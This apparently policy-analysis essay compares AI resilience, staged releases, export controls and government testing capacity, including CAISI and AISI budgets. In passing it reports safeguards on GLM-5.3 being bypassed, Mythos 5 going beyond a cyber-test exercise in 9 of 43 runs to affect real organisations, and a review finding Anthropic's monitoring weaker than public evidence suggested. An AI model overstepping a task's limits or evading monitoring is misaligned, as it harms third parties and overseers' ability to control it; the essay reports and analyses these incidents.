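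AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter post by one of the co-authors, makes a comparison with cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts and airbags made crashes less deadly, and speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving made them less likely. This did not require restricting who could own a car. But the decline came decades after cars had spread, so the comparison is not very reassuring if the buffer is only five months.

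Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt deliberately, in a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work, then return to the first step.

They use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to keep this cycle going, which is narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor's meaning. They expect the cycle to stall at the third step. People who understand a risk may fail to convince those who could act on it, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may not coordinate. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

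The framework sorts measures into types but does not rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that their examples are the best available. They also present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, not a replacement. One of their nine recommendations is that companies release their strongest models in stages, to give everyone else time to adapt.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a few trusted users access first and widens it later. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 founding partners and about 40 other organisations. Just Security describes this and a similar OpenAI scheme as attempts to give defenders a head start. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, any attacker who got past its safeguards would have had the capability at once. Holding it back could therefore give defenders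 at most the whole lag, between five and seven months in this case, because it could not stop other companies from building their own.

Developers of open models can use the method too, but they cannot reverse the release that ends each stage. Z.ai added about two weeks to the buffer by holding back GLM-5.3's parameters while selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Moonshot instead removed hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). AISI still judged Kimi K3.1 Pro to be the first open model at the level of Mythos 5.

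Z.ai disputes the idea of restricted access. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, not only the partners that a few companies choose. This matters for the formula because a programme that includes 50 organisations gives a head start only to those 50 and whoever uses their products. Everyone else might not start work until the capability is already public.

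### Government restrictions on Claude Fable and Mythos

The US government has also held models back. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on the Anthropic models to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI had only a marginal role.

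The benefit of such a block ends when an equivalent model becomes available elsewhere. For Mythos 5, it lasted at most about five months, from June until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. The real gain was probably smaller, because Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber already outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks and that researchers could find many of the same flaws without either model. The same week, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were close enough to make restrictions on Mythos pointless. Kimi K3's poor results in July suggest that he was early, but only by a couple of months.

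Anthropic built a narrower restriction into Fable 5 itself. When a request touches on a risky topic, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic applied the same rule to requests that looked like distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Blocking distillation could lengthen the buffer by making it harder for rivals to catch up. At first Anthropic did not tell users when it rerouted a request for suspected distillation. Researchers saw this as an attempt to hold back open-source AI and concentrate power in private companies, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, and Anthropic apologised.

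### Chip and cloud controls

Export controls on chips do little to stop someone from running a small model at home, but Toner thinks they can more realistically limit who can build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier models need. The controls can still indirectly affect how a given capability spreads, because the open models that spread it come mostly from Chinese companies that need large clusters to train them.

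Those companies had avoided earlier controls by renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to these overseas chips. That would delay its next big model by about six months.

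The buffer would probably grow by less, because other developers also release open models. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese open models disappeared and Amazon kept its pace, wide availability would come a little under three months later. This is a rough estimate based on general scores, and Ergo's lag in hacking ability could be quite different.

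Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputes that the next few years are especially critical, and so doubts the value of a short lead. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* replies that Chinese developers have lax safety standards and usually publish their models' parameters, so an American lead gives time to prepare for any potential attacker, not only the Chinese state. Huang also has a financial interest, because export controls prevent some of Nvidia's sales. But his doubt is reasonable for the slow defences, where three extra months would shorten the exposed period from 31 months to 28.

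China might delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities more than the United States does. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

### Earlier forecasting

All these measures postpone wide availability. Society can also gain time by seeing the capability coming sooner. Toner points to trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that developers register large training runs and report how much computing power they use, so that governments know where new abilities are likely to appear. In August 2026 IFP recommended that companies publish information on how far they have automated AI research, which could help others anticipate faster progress.

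A forecast made a year earlier adds twelve months to the buffer, more than any of the restrictions above could have added, and it doesn't take a product away from anyone. But governments and companies must spend money on a danger that no model has yet demonstrated. Forecasting may also fail when many capabilities arrive at once, and Toner admits that very fast progress could make her strategy fail.

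## Government capacity to oversee and use AI

Using the adaptation buffer is largely a job for governments. It requires noticing a dangerous capability early, working out which systems it threatens and getting their owners to act, and few private organisations have a reason to do this for a whole country. Governments also have to decide how their own offices should use AI.

### From model access to advice

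Britain and the United States each have a small public body that tests frontier models. AISI is a directorate of Britain's science department. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and told it to focus on national security and foreign models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the name CAISI is still common.

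Testers first need access to the model. They can download an open-weight model, but for a closed one they need the developer's cooperation, preferably before release and with the safeguards off, so that they can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block. They then turn a general worry into something they can measure. IFP's example is whether a model would meaningfully help someone develop a biological weapon. Tests on such subjects need specialists from other departments, such as Energy or Homeland Security.

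A model's score depends heavily on the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, so evaluators try several set-ups to find its best performance. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. They can advise the developer on what to fix, and other agencies on what to prepare for, only after doing this work.

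Testing a model without safeguards can cause harm. In 2026 AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on, as was its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident in August and has since changed its practice. A testing body therefore needs good security engineers as well as people who understand AI models.

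AISI has direct routes to the top of the British government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November, AISI's directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). CAISI has become less open. Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing its findings, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

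### Legal powers and independence

Neither body can force a company to hand over a model. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) as a research organisation and stated that it was not a regulator. AISI works with developers through agreements, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, October 2026) described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder.

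American oversight also depends on companies' consent. Companies can decline the review that Trump's June order offers. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check that they complied. The White House has created a Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

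CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI played only a marginal role in the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's models, so it does need more influence.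 But working closer to the president would make it easier to silence, particularly if it stops publishing its results.

### Staff and budgets

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. A loan from a federal technology fund raised CAISI's total for 2026 to about $15 million. AISI has reported having more than 100 technical staff.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its work and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. With the smaller budget, CAISI could run basic tests but do little to coordinate with industry or other countries. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues on the blog Noahpinion, pairs the larger budget with a staff of 184.

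IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to include the other costs of employing someone. For 184 people, that comes to $64.7 million. Overheads add 10 percent, making $71.1 million, and outside contracts and computing add another 18 percent. The total is $83.9 million, or about $456,000 a year per employee, which gives a rough idea of how many people the other proposals would pay for.

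| Budget or proposal | Amount per year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's funding for 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| House committee bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | 44 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | 110–219 |
| IFP's full version | $84 million | 184 |

Support for a larger CAISI extends beyond the president's opponents to the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded. The House Science Committee unanimously approved its CAISI bill in June. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number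 of technical experts CAISI could hire.

Fist and colleagues consider $84 million a minimum, but they care more about CAISI's autonomy than its size. They want CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, organise a group of outside evaluators, and place its own staff inside AI companies.

### Dependence on what companies disclose

Inside knowledge matters because a company's public account of its risks can leave out evidence that would change how readers judge those risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent known misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

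In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version of this part of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a government adviser with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

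Even these reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic has since given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that the company has no veto over what they publish.

In November METR published a second review, this time of the risks of automated AI research, for which it had received extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could say where it had done so and whether the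 redactions affected the findings.

AI companies sometimes do not know about incidents involving their own models. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached real systems, and reported three incidents in July. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, in which a first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Government inspectors could not read that many transcripts themselves, so they would have to rely on AI tools, preferably not only those of the company under inspection.

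In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that private access is enough and wants the evidence itself to be public. She argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and that researchers cannot develop safety standards while they must rely on opaque judgement. Fist and colleagues also favour publication in most cases, but would let companies share some sensitive information only with the government. They support parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

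Disclosure would still create work for the government. If CAISI placed six people in each of the six companies that joined the White House accord, as METR has done at Anthropic, it would need 36 staff for that alone, but its current $10 million in funding pays for about 22.

### Trials of AI assistants in government offices

Governments have mostly measured their own use of AI by asking staff how much time it saves. In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for a three-month trial with no control group. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year.

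The Department for Business and Trade tested the same product over the same months, with 1,000 licences, and reached a less favourable conclusion. It gave most licences to volunteers and about 30 percent to randomly chosen staff. Besides surveys and diaries, its evaluators watched people do set tasks with and without the assistant:

- Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although the time they saved on emails was tiny.
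- They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse.
- They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, even though people had reported saving time on data analysis in their diaries.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, but it had collected too little data to rule out a gain. Although 72 percent of users were satisfied, satisfaction is a poor measure of whether work has improved.

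Trials elsewhere have similar weaknesses. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to about 175 state employees, who reported saving 95 minutes on each day they used it, more than three times the British figure. Australia's trial of Copilot in the first half of 2024 covered about 7,600 staff, but only around a third of them used it daily. People can also be wrong about whether they saved any time. In a randomised experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

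A narrower task is easier to check. The British government tested a tool called Consult, which sorts responses into themes, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials could check its work against their own sorting, and they found the two nearly identical. The government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of analysis a year across all its consultations, though this is a projection from a small test.

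All these trials used older models, and current ones are much more capable. A new trial might well find larger gains, but it would need to measure how much work an office completes, how accurate that work is, and what happens to the time saved.

### Hiring, buying and data

Staff shortages, old computer systems and poor data can limit a government's use of AI, however good the models are. In March 2025 the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. It also warned that out-of-date systems and poor data would hold back the use of AI. Out-of-date systems made up an estimated 28 percent of central government's technology. An AI assistant cannot find records in an incompatible database, and it will repeat errors in the data it can use.

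American agencies have taken about 100 days on average to hire someone. The Trump administration's 2025 hiring plan sets a target of fewer than 80 days, shortens résumés to two pages and replaces applicants' ratings of their own skills with tests. In December 2025 the administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Other decisions have worked against recruitment. An October 2025 order requires a committee of senior leaders in each agency to approve new hires, and earlier that year the government closed 18F, an in-house team that built software for other agencies.

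Pay is another difficulty. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum to compete with AI companies. NIST has special authority to do this, but such authority doesn't help much if the agency lacks the budget.

Two White House memoranda from April 2025 set the main federal rules for how agencies use and buy AI. Before an agency uses AI as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether someone gets a benefit, it must test the system, assess its likely impact and arrange human oversight. Agencies can skip some of these requirements for small, time-limited pilots. The purchasing rules, which have applied to tenders since October 2025, direct agencies to avoid depending on one supplier. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

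In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency arranged for federal offices to get ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and made similar deals with other developers. Such prices make it easy to start a trial but hard to judge whether a tool is worth its normal price. An office that has reorganised its work around one product may also find it difficult to stop using it.

### New York's chatbot and the procedure fetish

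New York City showed how an AI service can fail when officials release it without adequate testing. In October 2023 the city launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions, using information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup found that it was telling people to break the law, for example by wrongly telling employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips and shops that they could refuse cash. When ten of The Markup's staff separately asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, the chatbot wrongly answered no every time.

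City lawyers could have written a hundred such questions and checked the answers before launch. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while the city worked on it. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would shut it down. The current federal rules might not have covered the chatbot, because it gave information and made no official decisions, even if people acted on what it told them.

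The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley describes the opposite problem in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), an article about American administrative law. He argues that strict procedures often fail to make government legitimate or to stop industries from capturing their regulators, the two grounds on which lawyers tend to defend them. Companies with large legal teams are the best placed to use consultations and lawsuits to delay rules they dislike, and a government that cannot deliver what it promised loses public trust even if it followed procedure carefully. Bagley accepts that some procedure is necessary but wants lawyers to weigh what each requirement achieves against what it prevents.

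The Paperwork Reduction Act is a good example of what Bagley has in mind. Before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions, a federal agency normally has to hold public comment periods of 60 and then 30 days and get White House approval. These rules usually also apply to a survey of most of an industry, even if the industry has fewer than ten members. If CAISI wanted to ask every frontier developer how far it had automated its research, the comment periods alone could use up three months of a five-month buffer unless CAISI obtained emergency clearance.

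An agency can have both failures at once, so a moderate amount of procedure won't necessarily fix them. It can spend a year on procurement paperwork and never check whether its chatbot gives correct answers. New York needed to test its chatbot's results, which might have taken a few days. Bagley objects to steps that agencies must complete whether or not they improve the result.

### Whether a weak government can follow the agenda

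In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan blame the US government's neglect of resilience on "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". A veto point is any place where one person or body can block a decision. A president can restrict a model almost alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry. But resilience depends on many bodies acting together, including those that must quickly warn hospitals, utilities and local governments. Restrictions also feel fairer to many people, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

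CAISI's budget fits this explanation well. Hardly anyone argues publicly that CAISI should stay as small as it is. OpenAI has asked for more money for it, and so has City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published by a free-market think tank. But after the unanimous committee vote, the bill still needed to pass both chambers, and it would only have authorised spending that Congress must approve separately. In September some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. After the November elections, science agencies' funding for 2027 was still unsettled and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

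The response to Mythos Preview was similarly uneven. Within days, the White House had set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of banks. Yet weeks later, CISA, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model, according to IFP. An earlier budget proposal, reported by Defense One (2025), would have cut the budget of the Energy Department's grid-protection office from $222 million to $179 million and its staff by more than 30 percent.

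Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience partly because they expect restrictions to fail, but by their own account the US government is bad at the tasks resilience requires. They answer that the country has to improve its normal policymaking anyway, for AI and for later technologies. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it doesn't help much with a capability that will spread in five months. CAISI's bill had been waiting for about five months when Moonshot released an open model comparable to Mythos 5.

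Restriction still requires some government capacity. A president can quickly order a company to withhold a model, but deciding which models to withhold, and when to release them, requires the same testers that resilience needs. Without them, the government may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Long-lasting restrictions would require even more from officials, because they get harder to enforce over time. Weak state capacity is therefore a better argument for short restrictions than for a permanent system of nonproliferation.

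Britain's experience suggests that a government can build one competent institution without first reforming the whole state. AISI went from an idea in 2023 to testing the world's leading models within about a year. But a British prime minister with a parliamentary majority faces fewer veto points than an American president, so this may be harder to copy in Washington. Money is a lesser obstacle. The full budget IFP proposes for CAISI is about the price of one F-35 fighter, and IFP notes that the Commerce Department could redirect some existing funds without waiting for Congress.

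Private bodies can supply some of the missing capacity. METR already does work at Anthropic that CAISI lacks the staff to do. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the administration may also let AI companies form a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises the equivalent body for American stockbrokers and must approve its rules. A self-regulatory body for AI would need a similar supervisor with enough expertise to notice when the companies' standards were too weak.

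Some parts of the agenda also need more from the federal government than others. A software company can fix its products and a hospital can buy a generator without a new law, though poorer hospitals may need money. A national warning system or a testing institute needs sustained public funding and staff. A government with little capacity could start by paying for simple protections and strengthening CAISI. Short delays in model releases could provide some of the time needed for this work.

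## Spreading AI use through the economy

Most people who use AI do so outside government, so the case for adoption depends mainly on firms and workers. The best-known theorist behind that case is Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whose work Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

### Ding's theory of national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. He thinks spreading such a technology quickly through the whole economy does more to put a country ahead than dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, because it raises productivity almost everywhere. Many scholars instead attribute a country's rise to dominating those industries.

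Spreading AI use through the economy can take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of electrification, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by adding electricity to their old buildings. The large gains came when they rearranged factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

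Ding therefore argues that broad engineering skills matter most. A country needs many people who can fit the technology to ordinary businesses, as well as a few brilliant inventors. During the first Industrial Revolution, British mechanics' institutes taught such skills in evening lectures. In the computer age, universities taught them through computer science degrees.

Japan is one of his historical cases. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had more people trained to use them, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

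In a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*), David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because its population was so much smaller. Ding replied that Japan's economy had reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s. This suggests that Japan was a real challenger, but it doesn't show that slow diffusion, rather than its smaller population, ended its challenge.

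Daniel Drezner's main criticism is that the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and the benefits may arrive decades after the politicians who funded them have left office. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding does not specify which institutions spread technology well, so people could call institutions good simply because diffusion happened. Ding accepts that this needs more research. He points to attempts to identify general-purpose technologies early from patents. He also suggests that governments neglect diffusion because its benefits are spread thinly over many groups, while support for a leading industry has a few obvious winners who will lobby for it.

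Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be different because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. None of Ding's historical technologies could do that. His evidence therefore supports adoption as a strategy for a technology like electricity, but it can't rule out the self-reinforcing lead that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

### Training, data, electricity and legal certainty

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in things that become more valuable as automation increases. Private companies tend to underinvest in these because their competitors would share the benefit. A company that trains its staff to use AI may lose them to a rival, for example, and no single company has much reason to put public records into a usable form. Governments can pay for worker training, publish their own data, and improve the electricity grid, which is needed to train and run AI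 models.

Adoption will hurt some people, including workers who lose their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger social safety nets, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

They also argue that regulation can help adoption as well as slow it. Badly drawn rules can slow it, for instance if a law treats all AI in insurance as high-risk, although reading a scanned form is much less risky than deciding a claim. But a business may also hold back because it does not know what the law allows. Two American examples show how rules can help.

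The first is the ESIGN Act of 2000. Before it passed, a company could not be sure every American court would accept a contract signed electronically. The act prohibits denying a contract or signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. It does not require a particular technology, and it kept some protections for consumers, who must agree before a company replaces legally required paper documents with electronic ones. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the act with building trust in online business but do not estimate how much difference it made. Some states already had similar laws, so online commerce would probably have grown without it.

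Growth after the 2016 drone rules is better documented. From 2014, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let businesses fly drones only under individual exemptions. The new rules, known as Part 107, allowed anyone who passed a test to fly a small drone commercially within set limits, such as keeping it in sight. By late 2017, according to DroneLife (2017), the FAA had issued about 70,000 pilot certificates, and owners had registered 102,800 drones for non-hobby use. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 481,760 certified pilots and 453,635 commercial registrations, almost seven times as many pilots and more than four times as many drones.

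Drones also became cheaper and better in those years, so the rules were not the only cause. The rules also did more than clarify the law, since they replaced case-by-case permission with general permission. They covered only the simpler flights. A rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, which long-distance delivery needs, was still under White House review in August 2026, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *AirData Tops 65M Flights, Prepares Fleets for Pending FAA Rules* (2026).

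An AI equivalent of the laws recognising electronic signatures might settle who pays when a hospital's AI system misreads a scan. Settling that is harder than recognising a signature, because the answer may depend on who built the model, who adapted it and how closely a doctor checked the result.

### National programmes in China, the United States and Europe

China has set the most ambitious targets. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. To meet these targets, the government plans to train workers, release material from publicly funded projects, encourage universities to give course credit for open-source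 work, and set up pilot bases where industries can test applications. A later plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, adds a target of 1,000 model enterprises.

The State Council did not explain how officials would calculate the penetration rate, which makes progress hard to judge. The best available figures count people who use generative AI. Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) reports 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population, and Huanqiu reported 602 million, or 42.8 percent, by December. China gained 266 million users in the six months before the initiative and 87 million in the next six. Growth often slows once the keenest people have joined, but nothing in these figures suggests that the initiative sped it up. Use has continued to rise since. TechNode's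 *QuestMobile* (2026) reports 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps in May 2026, up 85 percent in a year.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes many of the same measures. It supports worker training, more electricity generation, open-weight models and test sites where companies can try AI under lighter rules. But the plan is titled *Winning the Race* and presents these measures as a route to American dominance. It argues, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," in a passage that the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) quotes with approval.

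Adoption is therefore not always an alternative to racing. A government can carry out nearly every measure in this section while its main aim is still to build the most capable AI before its rivals do. The two can even reinforce each other, since customers who pay for AI help fund the next frontier model. Ding himself describes adoption as a way to compete with China. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he proposes that the United States train for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI.

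The European Union puts less emphasis on beating rivals. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directs about €1 billion towards adoption in industry and public services. The EU had already set a target for 75 percent of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier.

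| Programme | Target for adoption | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI Plus | Over 70% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | 42.8% of the population used generative AI in December 2025 |
| US AI Action Plan | No numerical target | 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024 |
| EU adoption policy | 75% of firms using cloud, big data or AI by 2030 | 20% of firms with ten or more staff used AI in 2025 |

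These figures don't show who is ahead, because the European one counts firms while the others count people, and the American one is more than a year older than the Chinese one. Experts also disagree. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the US Senate that China's weak record on diffusion left it far from being a science and technology superpower. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in using AI in places such as factories, ports and hospitals.

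### How widely Americans use AI at work

The American figure comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most of these people used AI infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor think people need time to change their habits and ways of working before a new tool makes much difference.

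AI has become far more capable since 2024, and companies are using it more widely. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, companies around the world that already used AI were giving more workers access to it and moving from pilot projects to company-wide use. The survey excluded companies that did not use AI, so it does not measure how common adoption is.

Wider use of AI isn't always an improvement. American hospitals adopted a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, problems that a survey of adoption would not have revealed.

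### Jackson's case for counting the costs

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that national advantage is better measured by the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, added up over time. Jackson expects these costs to persist. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and too quickly for anyone to step in, and AI agents make systems more like this. In the Deloitte survey, which Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

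Jackson describes four scenarios, in all of which AI brings large benefits. In the first, accidents are small and mostly local. Their costs consume most of the benefits in the second scenario, slightly exceed them in the third, and far exceed them in the fourth. He then imagines that one country wins the race to advanced AI and a runner-up gets it later but has costs 5 percent lower. In the second and third scenarios, the runner-up eventually comes out ahead.

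How soon this happens depends on the costs, for which Jackson gives no figures. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each country and the runner-up starts two years late. If the winner's annual cost is C and the runner-up's is 0.95C, then after t years the winner has gained (100 − C)t and the runner-up has gained (100 − 0.95C)(t − 2). The table shows when the runner-up overtakes the winner.

| Winner's annual cost | Winner's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | When the runner-up overtakes |
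|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (first scenario) | 90 | 90.5 | After 362 years |
| 50 (between the first and second) | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
| 90 (second scenario) | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| 102 (third scenario) | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| 200 (fourth scenario) | −100 | −90 | Ahead from the start, but both lose |

A 5 percent advantage is decisive only when accidents cost nearly as much as AI is worth. Jackson says the incidents so far have cost fairly little and have mostly hurt those who caused them, which is closest to the first scenario. In that scenario, resilience would change the result only if a country cut its costs by much more than 5 percent or started almost as early as the winner.

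The calculation also assumes that the winner's accidents do not spread. Jackson warns that they might, in which case they would harm the runner-up before it had any benefits of its own. One company's mistake can spread widely even without AI. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost an estimated $13 billion. Jackson also sets aside futures in which the first country to reach advanced AI gains a huge and lasting lead, so his argument will not persuade people who want to race because they expect such a lead.

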